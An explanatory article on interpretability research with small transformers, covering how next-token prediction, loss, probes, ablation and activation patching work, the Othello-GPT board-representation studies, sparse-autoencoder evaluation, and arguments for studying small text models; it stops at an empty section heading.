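# Interpretability of small text-generation language models: what toy and simple generative transformers have taught

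## What a small text-generating transformer is and how researchers look inside it

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that dates from 2017. A transformer learns to predict through training, which adjusts its millions or billions of parameters to improve its predictions. Since nobody writes the rules it uses, interpretability research tries to explain how the trained parameters produce those predictions.

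Much of that research starts with small models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied models with at most two layers, when GPT-3 had 96, hoping that the simple patterns they found would recur in larger models. Small models generate text one token at a time, as large ones do, and have mostly the same parts, but fewer of them.

### From a prompt to the next word

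Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, gave several models the prompt "Alice was so tired when she got back home so she went". A four-layer model that they had trained on simple children's stories continued with "straight to bed." This model, TinyStories-33M, has 12 attention heads in each layer and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers, according to Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*.

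A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries here. Common words usually get one token each, so this prompt becomes twelve tokens. A rarer word such as "decorations" may split into "decor" and "ations". The model then looks up each token's vector in its embedding table, which holds one vector for every vocabulary entry. Models of this family add a second vector that depends only on the token's position. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with the same vocabulary and width, has 50,257 token vectors and 1,024 position vectors, so its prompts cannot exceed 1,024 tokens (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). The token table alone has 38.6 million parameters.

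From here on, each of the twelve positions has its own running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back. Elhage and colleagues treat the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. It is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. The stream has hundreds of dimensions, so different layers can add their results in different directions without disturbing one another.

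Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. In a decoder-only transformer, the type that all these models belong to, a head can draw on the current position and earlier ones, never on later ones. At "went", the last position, each head computes a score for every token so far, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up what it takes from each token in proportion. For a current position i and a source position j, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this in a form equivalent to:

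score(i, j) = xᵢ · W_QK · xⱼᵀ / √64

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) · xⱼ · W_OV

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, and 64 is the number of dimensions each head works in (768 divided by 12). The softmax function turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the results. If "tired", "home" and "went" had scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the other tokens' weights were negligible, their weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

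W_QK, the QK circuit, determines which tokens the head attends to, and W_OV, the OV circuit, determines what it copies from them. Researchers can therefore study them separately. In the Alice story, a head's QK circuit might direct most of the attention from "went" to "tired", while its OV circuit turns the vector for "tired" into one that favours words about going to bed.

The feed-forward layer, or MLP, comes next and works on each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which would be 3,072 here. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its own input vector and passes it through a nonlinear function. It then multiplies its output vector by the result and adds that to the stream. Ferrando and colleagues describe this as a memory, in which the input vector is a pattern to detect and the output vector is what to add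 when the pattern is present. Many neurons respond to several unrelated patterns, because models can store more features than they have neurons (superposition). Researchers use learned dictionaries to separate the features.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "went" by an unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary entry. This produces 50,257 scores, called logits, which another softmax converts to probabilities. The full set of probabilities is easy to see in a model whose tokens are single characters. *Beyond Self-Attention*, a walk-through of a small six-block transformer, gives the model's probabilities for the next character after "my most gr": 0.819 for "a", 0.081 for "e", 0.059 for "i", 0.036 for "o" and almost nothing for the rest. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the logit for "a"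 is higher than the logit for "e" by ln(0.819 / 0.081), or about 2.3.

To write text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. A random draw from the distribution above would give "a" about eight times in ten. Always taking the most probable token, known as sampling at zero temperature, gives the same text every time. Eldan and Li generated most of their printed examples this way. For the Alice prompt, the first run yields "straight", the second run, on thirteen tokens, yields "to", and the third yields "bed".

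### Loss and KL divergence

Researchers usually measure how well a model predicts by its loss. The model reads a real text and predicts the next token at every position. The loss at one position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average this over the text. If the character model's "gr" is the start of "gracious", its loss on the next letter is −ln 0.819, or 0.20 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If the word is "great", the loss is 2.51 nats. The average of the two is 1.36 nats. TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting such models, calls this quantity cross-entropy loss. Losses depend on the tokenizer. A model that spreads probability evenly over 50,257 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats per token, while one that spreads it over 4,096 has a loss of only 8.3, so a raw comparison between models with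 different vocabularies means little.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions, such as a model's predictions before and after part of it is altered. For an original distribution P and an altered one Q, it is the sum over all tokens of P × ln(P / Q). Suppose the intact model gave "to" a probability of 0.7, "straight" 0.2 and "outside" 0.1, and the altered model gave them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The KL divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3), or 0.13 nats. If the next word in the story were "straight", the loss would be 1.61 for both models, even though their predictions differ. KL divergence reflects the shift towards "outside", but it doesn't measure which model predicts better. It also depends on the order of the distributions, and swapping P and Q here gives 0.16 nats.

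### Four tools for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the text from a model's internal activations. Riemenschneider's course slides *GPT-2 small* (2024) outline a typical set-up, which uses logistic regression on 25,533 words from a grammatically annotated corpus and holds back a fifth of the data for testing. Finke and colleagues used probes to recover the topic, theme and style of whole stories, and found that accuracy in their two largest models was roughly 30% lower near the first layers. They take this as a sign that the models detect these properties internally, since the properties are less explicit in the words alone. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, and a powerful enough probe may have learned the task itself. A common check is to train the same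 probe on randomised labels and measure how much its accuracy drops.

Ablation tests how a model's predictions change without a given part. Researchers replace the output of an attention head or a neuron with zeros, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on some other input, and then measure the change in loss, KL divergence or logit difference. A large change means that the prediction depended on that part, but doesn't show what the part was computing. The size of the change can also overstate or understate the part's importance. Ferrando and colleagues note that zeros can push a model into a state that it never reaches on real text, so some of the damage may come from the replacement itself. Later layers can also compensate for the missing part, making a component that normally contributes to the prediction appear unimportant.

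In activation patching, the replacement value comes from a run on a second, carefully chosen prompt. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". Copying the output of one feed-forward layer from the Paris run into the Rome run flips the prediction from Italy to France, which locates the information about the country at that layer and position. One could do the same with the Alice example by swapping "tired" for "hungry" and tracing where the difference between the two runs reaches the last position. Patching is more specific than ablation because everything the prompts have in common stays fixed. But the result applies only to the contrast the researcher built into the prompts, and good pairs take work to design. The basic version also measures a total effect, including everything later layers do with the patched value. Path patching changes the value only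 along chosen connections, so researchers can find out which later component uses it.

The fourth tool, direct logit attribution, needs no intervention. Because the final vector is a sum of everything the components have written, a researcher can multiply a single head's output by the unembedding matrix to calculate how much that head added to each logit. If a head adds 1.2 to "straight" and 0.2 to "outside", it raises the logit difference by 1.0 and so multiplies the odds of "straight" over "outside" by about 2.7. Only the difference matters, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The sum is exact only if the researcher holds fixed the rescaling, called layer normalisation, that the model applies to the final vector. The method measures only direct effects, so a first-layer head that contributes only by feeding a later head may score close to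 zero. Even in a one-layer model, a head can affect the output through the feed-forward layer that follows it, which this method does not measure.

### The models and their training text

Some of the small models in common use were trained on the same kind of text as large ones. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 framework, released twelve models with one to four layers, which he describes in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. Four have only attention heads, four add ordinary feed-forward layers, and four use a different activation function, SoLU, which Anthropic researchers designed to make neurons easier to interpret. Models of the same depth started from the same random weights and were trained on the data in the same order, so differences between them come from the architecture.

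EleutherAI, a research group, built the Pythia models with interpretability in mind. All sizes process their training data in the same order, and EleutherAI published 154 snapshots of each model's training (*Pythia-70M* model card). The *Pythia-14M-deduped* card says the smallest size was added later because interpretability researchers had asked for a smaller model with the same training set-up. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how models resolve ambiguous words, used Pythia-14M to develop its method and ran that method on all 154 snapshots. GPT-2 small is the largest of these small models and among the most studied. Its main drawback, according to the *Model Selection Guide*, is that OpenAI released no training snapshots.

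None of these models writes well. Eldan and Li observed that models of around 125 million parameters, including GPT-2 small, rarely stay coherent for more than a few words. They wondered whether this was because English is difficult or because the training text is so broad, since a model trained on web text has to learn facts from every field as well as grammar. They therefore had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a corpus of short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Repeated requests for such stories produce nearly the same story each time, even when the sampling is quite random. To force variety, they made a list of about 1,500 basic words, and each request named a random verb, noun and adjective from it (for example "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient") and a random set of features, such as a dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending.

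Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, or with a single layer, learned to write fluent and consistent stories from this corpus, but their reasoning was less reliable. In one prompt, Lily likes cats and dogs, her mother refuses her a dog, and the text ends with "so instead she asked". The four-layer model continued with "her dad for a cat", while a model with 2.5 million parameters had her ask her mother for a dog again.

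The stories turned out to be less varied than Eldan and Li had hoped. Finke and colleagues found that 59% of them contain the phrase "once upon a time" and 28% contain "there was a little". This is a problem for interpretability because a model can lower its loss by memorising stock openings, which then show up in its weights. The corpus also had duplicates, encoding errors and some graphic violence, and its stories were not labelled by topic.

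They generated the replacement, SimpleStories, with the newer GPT-4o-mini, specifying a topic, a theme, a style and a narrative feature for each story. They also specified the part of speech and initial letter of the first word, so that stories would differ from the start. The dataset has about 2 million stories in English and as many in Japanese. The most frequent four-word phrase in the English set, "took a deep breath", occurs in 7.5% of stories. GPT-4o-mini also rated the new stories as more diverse and about as simple. That rating calls for some caution because the same model wrote the stories, but the phrase counts don't depend on any judge. The labels vary in quality. Given only the text, GPT-4o-mini recovered the topic 49% of the time and the style 14.5%, both better than chance.

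| Models | Layers | Parameters, with embeddings | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda's twelve toy language models | 1 to 4 | about 53M (one layer) to 63M (four layers), for those with ordinary feed-forward layers | 22 billion tokens: 80% web text, 20% Python code |
| TinyStories models | 1 to 8 | 68M for TinyStories-33M | TinyStories |
| SimpleStories models | 4 to 12 | 1.25M, 5M, 11M, 30M and 35M | SimpleStories, English |
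| Pythia-14M | 6 | 14M | the Pile (mixed English text and code), duplicates removed; 300 billion tokens |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 70M | the Pile; 300 billion tokens |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 124M | 40 GB of internet text |

Parameter counts are easy to misread because some leave out the embeddings. TinyStories-33M has 68 million parameters in all, and Finke and colleagues, who include embeddings in the counts that name their own models, report that the discrepancy has caused misunderstandings. The sizes of Nanda's models can be calculated from their weight files, at four bytes per parameter. The file is 213 megabytes for the one-layer *GELU_1L512W_C4_Code* and 254 megabytes for the four-layer *GELU_4L512W_C4_Code*, so three extra layers add only about 10 million parameters to the one-layer model's 53 million. Pythia-14M also consists mostly of embeddings, with just 1.2 million of its 14 million parameters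 outside the embedding tables. SimpleStories models keep these tables much smaller by using a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and the smallest version has four layers and 1.25 million parameters, including embeddings.

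## What transformers trained on board games showed

Othello-GPT is a toy-task model, a transformer trained on a game or algorithm whose rules researchers know completely. Given any list of Othello moves, a short program can work out what is on every square and which moves are legal. Researchers can therefore check the model's predictions, and their theories about its internals, against the right answer.

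In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can change squares on the far side of the board, and a disc may change colour several times in a game.

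### Learning legal moves from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT only on lists of moves. The model has eight layers, a residual stream of 512 numbers and about 25 million parameters. Each token stands for one of the 60 squares that players can fill, such as E3. Nothing in the data indicates that there is a board, that discs have colours or that E3 is next to E4.

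The main training set was 20 million games of random legal moves. Since the games follow no strategy, the best prediction splits the probability evenly among the legal moves, giving 0.25 to each of the four legal opening moves. On games held back from training, the model's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. For a second version, trained on about 112,000 championship games, the rate was 5.17%.

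Li and colleagues tested whether the low error rate came from memorising games. They removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new model on the rest. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model must compute legal moves in some way that works on games it has never seen.

### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues next tested whether the model represents the board internally. For each square, they trained a probe to classify it as black, white or empty from the residual stream at the latest move. Linear probes, which score each option with a weighted sum of the residual stream's 512 numbers, were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, only slightly better than the roughly 27% error rate of the same probes on an untrained model. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained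 model. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in a nonlinear form.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions, however, that the nonlinear probe may have computed the board state itself rather than read it from the model. The probe's failure on the untrained model makes this less likely, but stronger evidence comes from changing the model's internal representation of the board and observing its predictions.

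If E6 held a white disc, for example, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified the square as black. They repeated the edit at each of the last five layers, because after an edit at only one layer, later layers could still use unedited information. They then compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal if E6 really were black, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. Across 1,000 cases, the edited model averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions.

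Another 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can reach. Errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training data could not have shown the model which moves are legal on such boards, so this is good evidence that the model derives legal moves from the board information that the probes read.

### Why "mine" and "theirs" worked

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the Othello model represents the board linearly. The model predicts moves for both players, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes that classified squares as mine, theirs or empty reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for probes that classified them as black, white or empty.

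A small example shows why the choice of labels matters. Let m be +1 if the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m and t have the same sign, so m + t is +2 or −2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Because 0 lies between −2 and +2, no single threshold on m + t separates the colours, and other weighted sums of m and t fail too. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the absolute value of m + t, which is 2 for black and 0 for white. The nonlinear probes could therefore have recovered the colours from a linear mine/theirs code.

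The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "theirs" to "mine" by adding the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer. This left 0.10 errors per case, about as few as with the earlier gradient method. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors per case. They also found attention heads that attend only to every second move, as one would expect if the model collects each player's moves separately.

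High accuracy on a board can still be misleading, because many discs never change colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, October 2026) measured how much of the board one can predict from where each player placed discs, without working out any flips. The test used the original model and 1,000 random games.

| Method | Black/white/empty | Mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Disc placement, no flips | 0.80 | 0.81 |
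| Linear probe | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.892 | 0.985 |

The linear black/white probe does worse than a method that ignores flips, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model computes them. The linear mine/theirs probe scores 0.986, which covers 92% of the gap between that method's 0.81 and a perfect score. This percentage is a better measure of what the model has computed than the raw score, although a baseline that guessed some of the flips would shrink the gap. Garg's nonlinear black/white score is lower than the original of about 98%, probably in part because Garg's probes had fewer training positions.

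The linear code has further structure. Separate probes for 64 squares and three states give 192 directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg rebuilt these from one vector per square and one per state in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026). The state vectors need only two dimensions, which roughly separate empty from occupied and mine from theirs. The resulting probe was 99% accurate with 57.5% as many parameters as the separate probes. Edits based on it left almost no errors, even when changing several squares at once.

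### How the model gets from moves to a board

*MetaOthello* (2026), a framework for building variants of Othello, defines each game by a starting board, a rule that updates the board after a move and a rule that lists the legal moves. An ordinary program would apply the update rule after every move. Othello-GPT can't do this within one pass, as Nanda and colleagues point out, because a game can last 60 moves and the model has only eight layers. It also can't rely on passing a finished board from one move to the next, because if the board after move 20 is complete only at the end of layer 5, the model can't use it until layer 6 when it processes move 21. The model therefore has to work out much of each board again from the list of moves.

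Empty squares in Othello are easy to identify because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Attention heads in the first layer copy the earlier moves to the current position, and Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy straight after that step. The colour of a piece is harder to track because later moves can flip it.

A 2024 analysis described the model's solution as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that are usually right. One example is a neuron in layer 1 (counting from 0). If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is right if A4 and D4 have just trapped the two discs between them. But the neuron doesn't respond to the discs' colours, so it sometimes fires when they haven't been trapped, and later layers have to correct the board. The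 rule also covers only these squares, so the same pattern one row down needs another rule.

Other neurons, mostly in layers 4 to 6, detect patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty square followed in a straight line by an opponent's disc and then one of the player's own. The 2024 analysis counted 1,036 such patterns and found neurons that matched about three-quarters of them almost perfectly.

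Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the state of every square, the latest move and the discs that had just flipped. Each path through a tree has at most four yes-or-no tests, so it can be read as a short rule, for example that one square is empty, the next holds an opponent's disc and the one beyond holds the player's own. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

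To test whether the model uses these rules, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make the same square legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row, and set the neurons for the first pattern to zero. The move's probability fell by 0.057 on average when only the first pattern made it legal, and by 0.031 when only the second did. Away from the centre of the board, the probability fell to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases for the first pattern and 0.76% for the second. The neurons clearly contribute to the rules that the trees describe, but the move usually keeps much of its probability without them. The researchers take this as a sign that their analysis is missing other mechanisms.

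### When the model breaks the rules

In November 2026, Cao, Hindupur and Ba reported in *From States to Dynamics* that 885 of 1,000 complete games generated by randomly sampling the model's moves contained no illegal move. That works out at about one illegal move in 500. Li and colleagues' error rate was much lower because they checked only the model's most probable move, whereas sampling sometimes picks an improbable one.

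They divided illegal moves into those onto an occupied square, those that trap nothing for either player, and those that would be legal only for the opponent. To see how the model processes illegal moves, they replaced one move in a real game with an illegal one and trained linear probes on the layer-5 activations. A probe that distinguished legal from illegal moves had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen illegal move would score higher than a randomly chosen legal one 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second probe classified moves as legal or as one of the three illegal kinds with 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

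Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled illegal moves. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next, and treats an unusually small shift as a sign of an illegal move. Its AUROC was only 0.68, rising to about 0.75 when they measured the shift in the features of a sparse autoencoder. They changed nothing inside the model, so these results do not show whether it uses the information about legality. They had also inserted most of the illegal moves themselves.

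They also tested how the internal board changes by comparing 1,000 moves that flip exactly one disc with other legal moves in the same positions that leave that disc alone. The probe's score for "mine" over "theirs" on that disc's square differed by about 14 logits between the two moves. The internal board therefore responds to individual flips as the rules require.

### A world model or a set of local rules

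Li and colleagues called the internal board a world model, meaning an understandable model of the process that produces the sequences. Most of the evidence fits both this view and the local-rules account. Rules in the early layers help to build the board, and rules in layers 5 and 6 use it to find legal moves. Singh and colleagues' trees take the state of the board as their input, and they worked about as well when that state came from the model's own activations.

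The local rules are evidence against the stronger claim that the model has learned Othello's rules in the general form a person would use to explain them. The model seems to use separate versions of the rule about trapped discs for different parts of the board, where a person needs only one. This isn't settled, because more than half the neurons in layer 5 have no good description yet. Singh and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Maar of circuits that carry changes of ownership across moves and don't have the form of local rules.

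The model doesn't always need the whole board either. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where the board was entirely correct with the first layer where the predicted moves were correct. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. By then most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. But the model still uses the board late in the game, perhaps alongside such rules. When the researchers edited the board in positions after move 30, the predictions changed to match, and errors fell from 1.988 to 0.112 per case.

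The training data matters too. Cao and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Vafa and others, which found that the model trained on championship games could accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of the model's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The model trained on random games did not have these problems. The championship model's failures are a serious objection to calling its board a world model, since a model that tracked the board reliably would give the same legal moves for the same board, whichever sequence led to it.

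In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extend the case for a world model to seven language models, including GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA-2. After training on Othello, the models had learned similar board features, which could be matched to the board with up to 99% accuracy. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one architecture, but it doesn't show how each model computes the board. For the model trained on random games, the editing experiments justify the term "world model" in a limited sense. That model represents the board and uses this representation to predict moves, but computes it largely from rules specific to particular squares.

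### Using known boards to test other methods

Once researchers could reliably read the board state from a model's activations, they could use it to test methods that don't start from labelled examples. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), Karvonen, Wright and colleagues did this for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They trained more than 500 SAEs for Othello-GPT and as many for a chess model with the same architecture.

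The chess model was trained on 16 million human games written as text, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". Its moves are legal 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can recover the board state from its activations. Some SAE features matched chess situations, including a knight on a particular square and a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board.

Karvonen and colleagues used two scores based on F1, which is high only when predictions catch most true cases and raise few false alarms. For coverage, they found the single feature that best predicts each fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on F3", and averaged the F1 scores. For reconstruction, they identified which facts each feature predicts with at least 95% precision, then used all the active features together to rebuild boards from new games.

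| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs recovered most of the board, but usually without a separate feature for each fact. For example, a feature that is active only for one common arrangement with a knight on F3 can help rebuild the board, but it misses most positions with a knight on that square. Linear probes did better on both scores, though they have the advantage of being trained on the correct answers.

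Karvonen and colleagues also found a difference between SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features that the usual measures missed. The two sizes looked equally good when judged by how many features were active at once and how well the model worked when the SAE's reconstruction replaced its own activations, but the larger SAEs had better board scores. Both board scores depend on a list of facts that the researchers chose, so a feature that matters to the model but isn't on the list doesn't raise either score. The researchers expected that developing comparable measures for natural language would be a significant challenge.

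## Why move from games to text, and what changes when the output is free

Othello is much simpler than language. A model that predicts its moves never has to recall a fact or keep track of who is speaking. In December 2022, two months after the first Othello-GPT results, Nanda argued for more work on models that have only a few layers but are trained on ordinary text in the same way as large models.

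### The case for small text models

Nanda's first reason was that small text models are easier to make progress on. People can read a language model's input and output, and a model with one or two layers has little room for complicated computation between them. In a one-layer model, each neuron's output goes straight to the logits, so a researcher can see directly which words the neuron makes more or less likely.

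Nanda's other reasons concerned large models. Mechanisms in a small text model may recur in a large one, since both learn from similar text. His main example was the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it. Elhage and colleagues had found these heads in two-layer models without feed-forward layers, and Nanda and his collaborators then found them in every larger language model they examined. Small models also give researchers practice in reverse engineering. The idea of separating a head's QK and OV circuits came from work on small models and proved useful in larger ones, though Nanda warned that some techniques that work well on toy models work less well on larger models.

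Another reason to study text, according to *LOLAMEME* (2024), is that the synthetic tasks common in interpretability research, such as recall or arithmetic, involve only a few operations, while real language requires many more, along with a large stock of memorised facts. Simple stories capture only part of this complexity. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which trains its models on TinyStories, suggests that such simple text is unlikely to produce very intricate circuits but is rich enough for simpler ones, such as those that work out who receives something in a sentence.

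Nanda granted that nobody ultimately needs to know how a two-layer model works, but he guessed that enough would carry over to larger models to justify a good deal of work, as long as researchers carefully tested whether it did. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Batson and colleagues warn that a focus on toy models may encourage methods that fail in the settings that matter for safety. They give the same warning about studies of a few selected tasks in larger models. But they also see a benefit in shared small models, which they compare to the fruit flies and mice used in biology, because laboratories that study the same model can check each other's results and reuse each other's tools. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since moved from ambitious reverse engineering towards more practical goals, as he explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*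 (2025).

### The case for staying with known answers

Games and algorithms let researchers check their conclusions. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, describe the problem that arises without such a check. If a researcher looks for a grammatical rule inside a language model and doesn't find it, the model may not have learned the rule, the method may have missed it, or fluent English may not depend on it. In Othello, the researcher always knows the correct board and the legal moves, though some doubt of this kind remains because a model can sometimes find a legal move without tracking the whole board.

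Nanda agreed that algorithmic tasks are good for learning and for testing methods because their answers are known, but he was less excited about models trained on them than about other kinds of model. For example, he had found that a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, converts the numbers to frequencies and adds them with trigonometric identities. He guessed that none of this would apply to other problems.

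Game models and text models are therefore useful for different things. If a method can't recover an Othello board that the model is known to use, the method is faulty, and a text model could not have shown this so clearly. But a method that succeeds on Othello may still fail on text.

### Synthetic grammars as a middle step

A probabilistic grammar is a list of weighted rewriting rules, such as one that replaces "sentence" with a noun phrase and a verb phrase. A program generates text by applying the rules at random according to their weights. Because the researcher has the full list, a program can also calculate the true probability of every next word.

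Jumelet and Zuidema built a grammar fairly close to English. They derived about 2.5 million rules from 500,000 sentences in books, then used them to generate 7.5 million new sentences as training text. They can calculate the lowest loss that any model could reach on this text, which nobody can do for natural English.

Text generated from a simple grammar is less rich than natural text. The grammar can specify that "dog" is a noun and "bark" a verb, but not that dogs are more likely to bark than cats are. Jumelet and Zuidema reduced this problem by splitting their grammar's 96 categories into 718 narrower ones. Their grammar still generates each sentence separately, so no character or event carries over from one sentence to the next.

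Other researchers design grammars to be hard rather than natural. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) rejects the grammars of programming languages like Python as too easy, since a program can parse them from left to right without ambiguity. In the grammars it uses instead, checking whether a string follows the rules typically requires comparing many ways of dividing it up. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) lists several more uses of artificial languages, including a study of abilities that appear suddenly during training.

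There is some evidence that models trained on grammars develop the same mechanisms as models trained on natural text. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, trained transformers on two kinds of synthetic text, one generated from a grammar with nested structure and the other from statistics of short token sequences. They compared both with OLMo-1B, a model trained on natural language. Induction heads appeared in OLMo-1B and the grammar-trained models, but not in the models trained on short-sequence statistics. The same was true of later layers' tendency to compensate when a researcher removes an earlier part of the model.

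But knowing the grammar doesn't guarantee that a model's parts will make sense. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) studies transformers trained on nested brackets, a very simple grammar, and proves that single components, such as a head's attention scores, need not have an intuitive meaning. Researchers can still try to explain the circuit as a whole.

### From legal moves to degrees of probability

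Suppose an Othello position has ten legal moves. Moves in the training games are chosen at random, so each has a true probability of 0.1 and the lowest possible loss is ln 10, about 2.30 nats. A model that gives 1% of its probability to illegal moves and splits the rest evenly among the legal ones has a loss of 2.31, so it has almost nothing left to learn about this position. Any illegal move is an error, so Li and colleagues could score their model by checking whether its top prediction was legal.

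Suppose that in a set of stories, "The dog ran to the" is followed by "park" 40% of the time, "door" 30%, "girl" 20% and "ball" 10%. The lowest possible average loss on that next word is 1.28 nats. A model that gave each of the four words a probability of 0.25 would have an average loss of 1.39. An even split gave the lowest possible loss in the game, but here it gives a higher loss than matching the frequencies, even though all four words are acceptable.

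Real text has no short list of allowed next words. A dog running to the moon would be unusual, but a children's story might include it. To see how varied good continuations are, researchers can ask people to guess the next word. *Learning to vary* (Groot, Lacunes and Ilia, 2025) uses such guesses from the Provo Corpus, which has answers from about 40 people for each of 2,687 contexts. Suppose 40 people gave 20 different words for one context, each word twice. If these answers matched the true distribution, the best possible loss would be ln 20, about 3.00 nats, which is higher than for the ten legal moves.

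But the guesses can't replace a list of legal moves, because people differ so much. Groot and colleagues divided the people who answered each context into two groups and compared their answers using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no words in common. The average distance was 0.44 between the groups and 0.61 between people and GPT-2 small. Some of the 0.44 must come from the groups being small. *Predict the Next Word* (2024) found that GPT-2 matched people least well in contexts with the largest number of plausible answers, where a small sample of people is least reliable too. People's guesses also aren't exactly what a language model learns to predict, since it trains on what writers wrote.

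The loss of a text model is hard to interpret. A loss of 3 nats on a passage may mean that the model is missing something or just that the passage is unpredictable. Researchers can only compare the loss with those of other models.

### No board inside the story

Researchers could check Othello-GPT's internals because a program can label every square of the board. For a story, someone could label which characters are present, what each of them wants and whether a quotation is still open. But no such list is ever complete, and the model may represent things that nobody thought to label.

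One response is to look for parts of the problem that have a known answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes this approach because a complete algorithm for next-token prediction is hard to write down. It sorts the next tokens in 100 sentences of web text into groups, such as articles and prepositions, and looks for groups where GPT-2's processing resembles the processing involved in a simpler task, identifying parts of speech. For the groups that show this resemblance, researchers can start from the simpler problem, but predicting a name or the next event in a plot takes more than grammar.

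### Thousands of behaviours and one loss

Every prediction in Othello requires finding the legal moves. In a story, one token may complete a word, the next may close a quotation, and another may depend on a name from the first line. The loss averages over all of these tokens, so if a circuit improves the prediction by 2 nats on only one token in a thousand, removing it raises the average loss by just 0.002 nats. An ablation experiment that measured only the average could easily miss the circuit.

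Researchers usually choose a single behaviour to study before they start. Nanda suggested running two models, one a layer deeper than the other, on the same text and looking for tokens that the deeper model predicts much better. Predicting these tokens may depend on a circuit that the shallower model can't implement. He recommended starting with Python code, which is more regular than English. He also advised looking for inputs on which the model fails, because it is easy to invent an elaborate explanation for a simple behaviour.

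### Longer answers and branching texts

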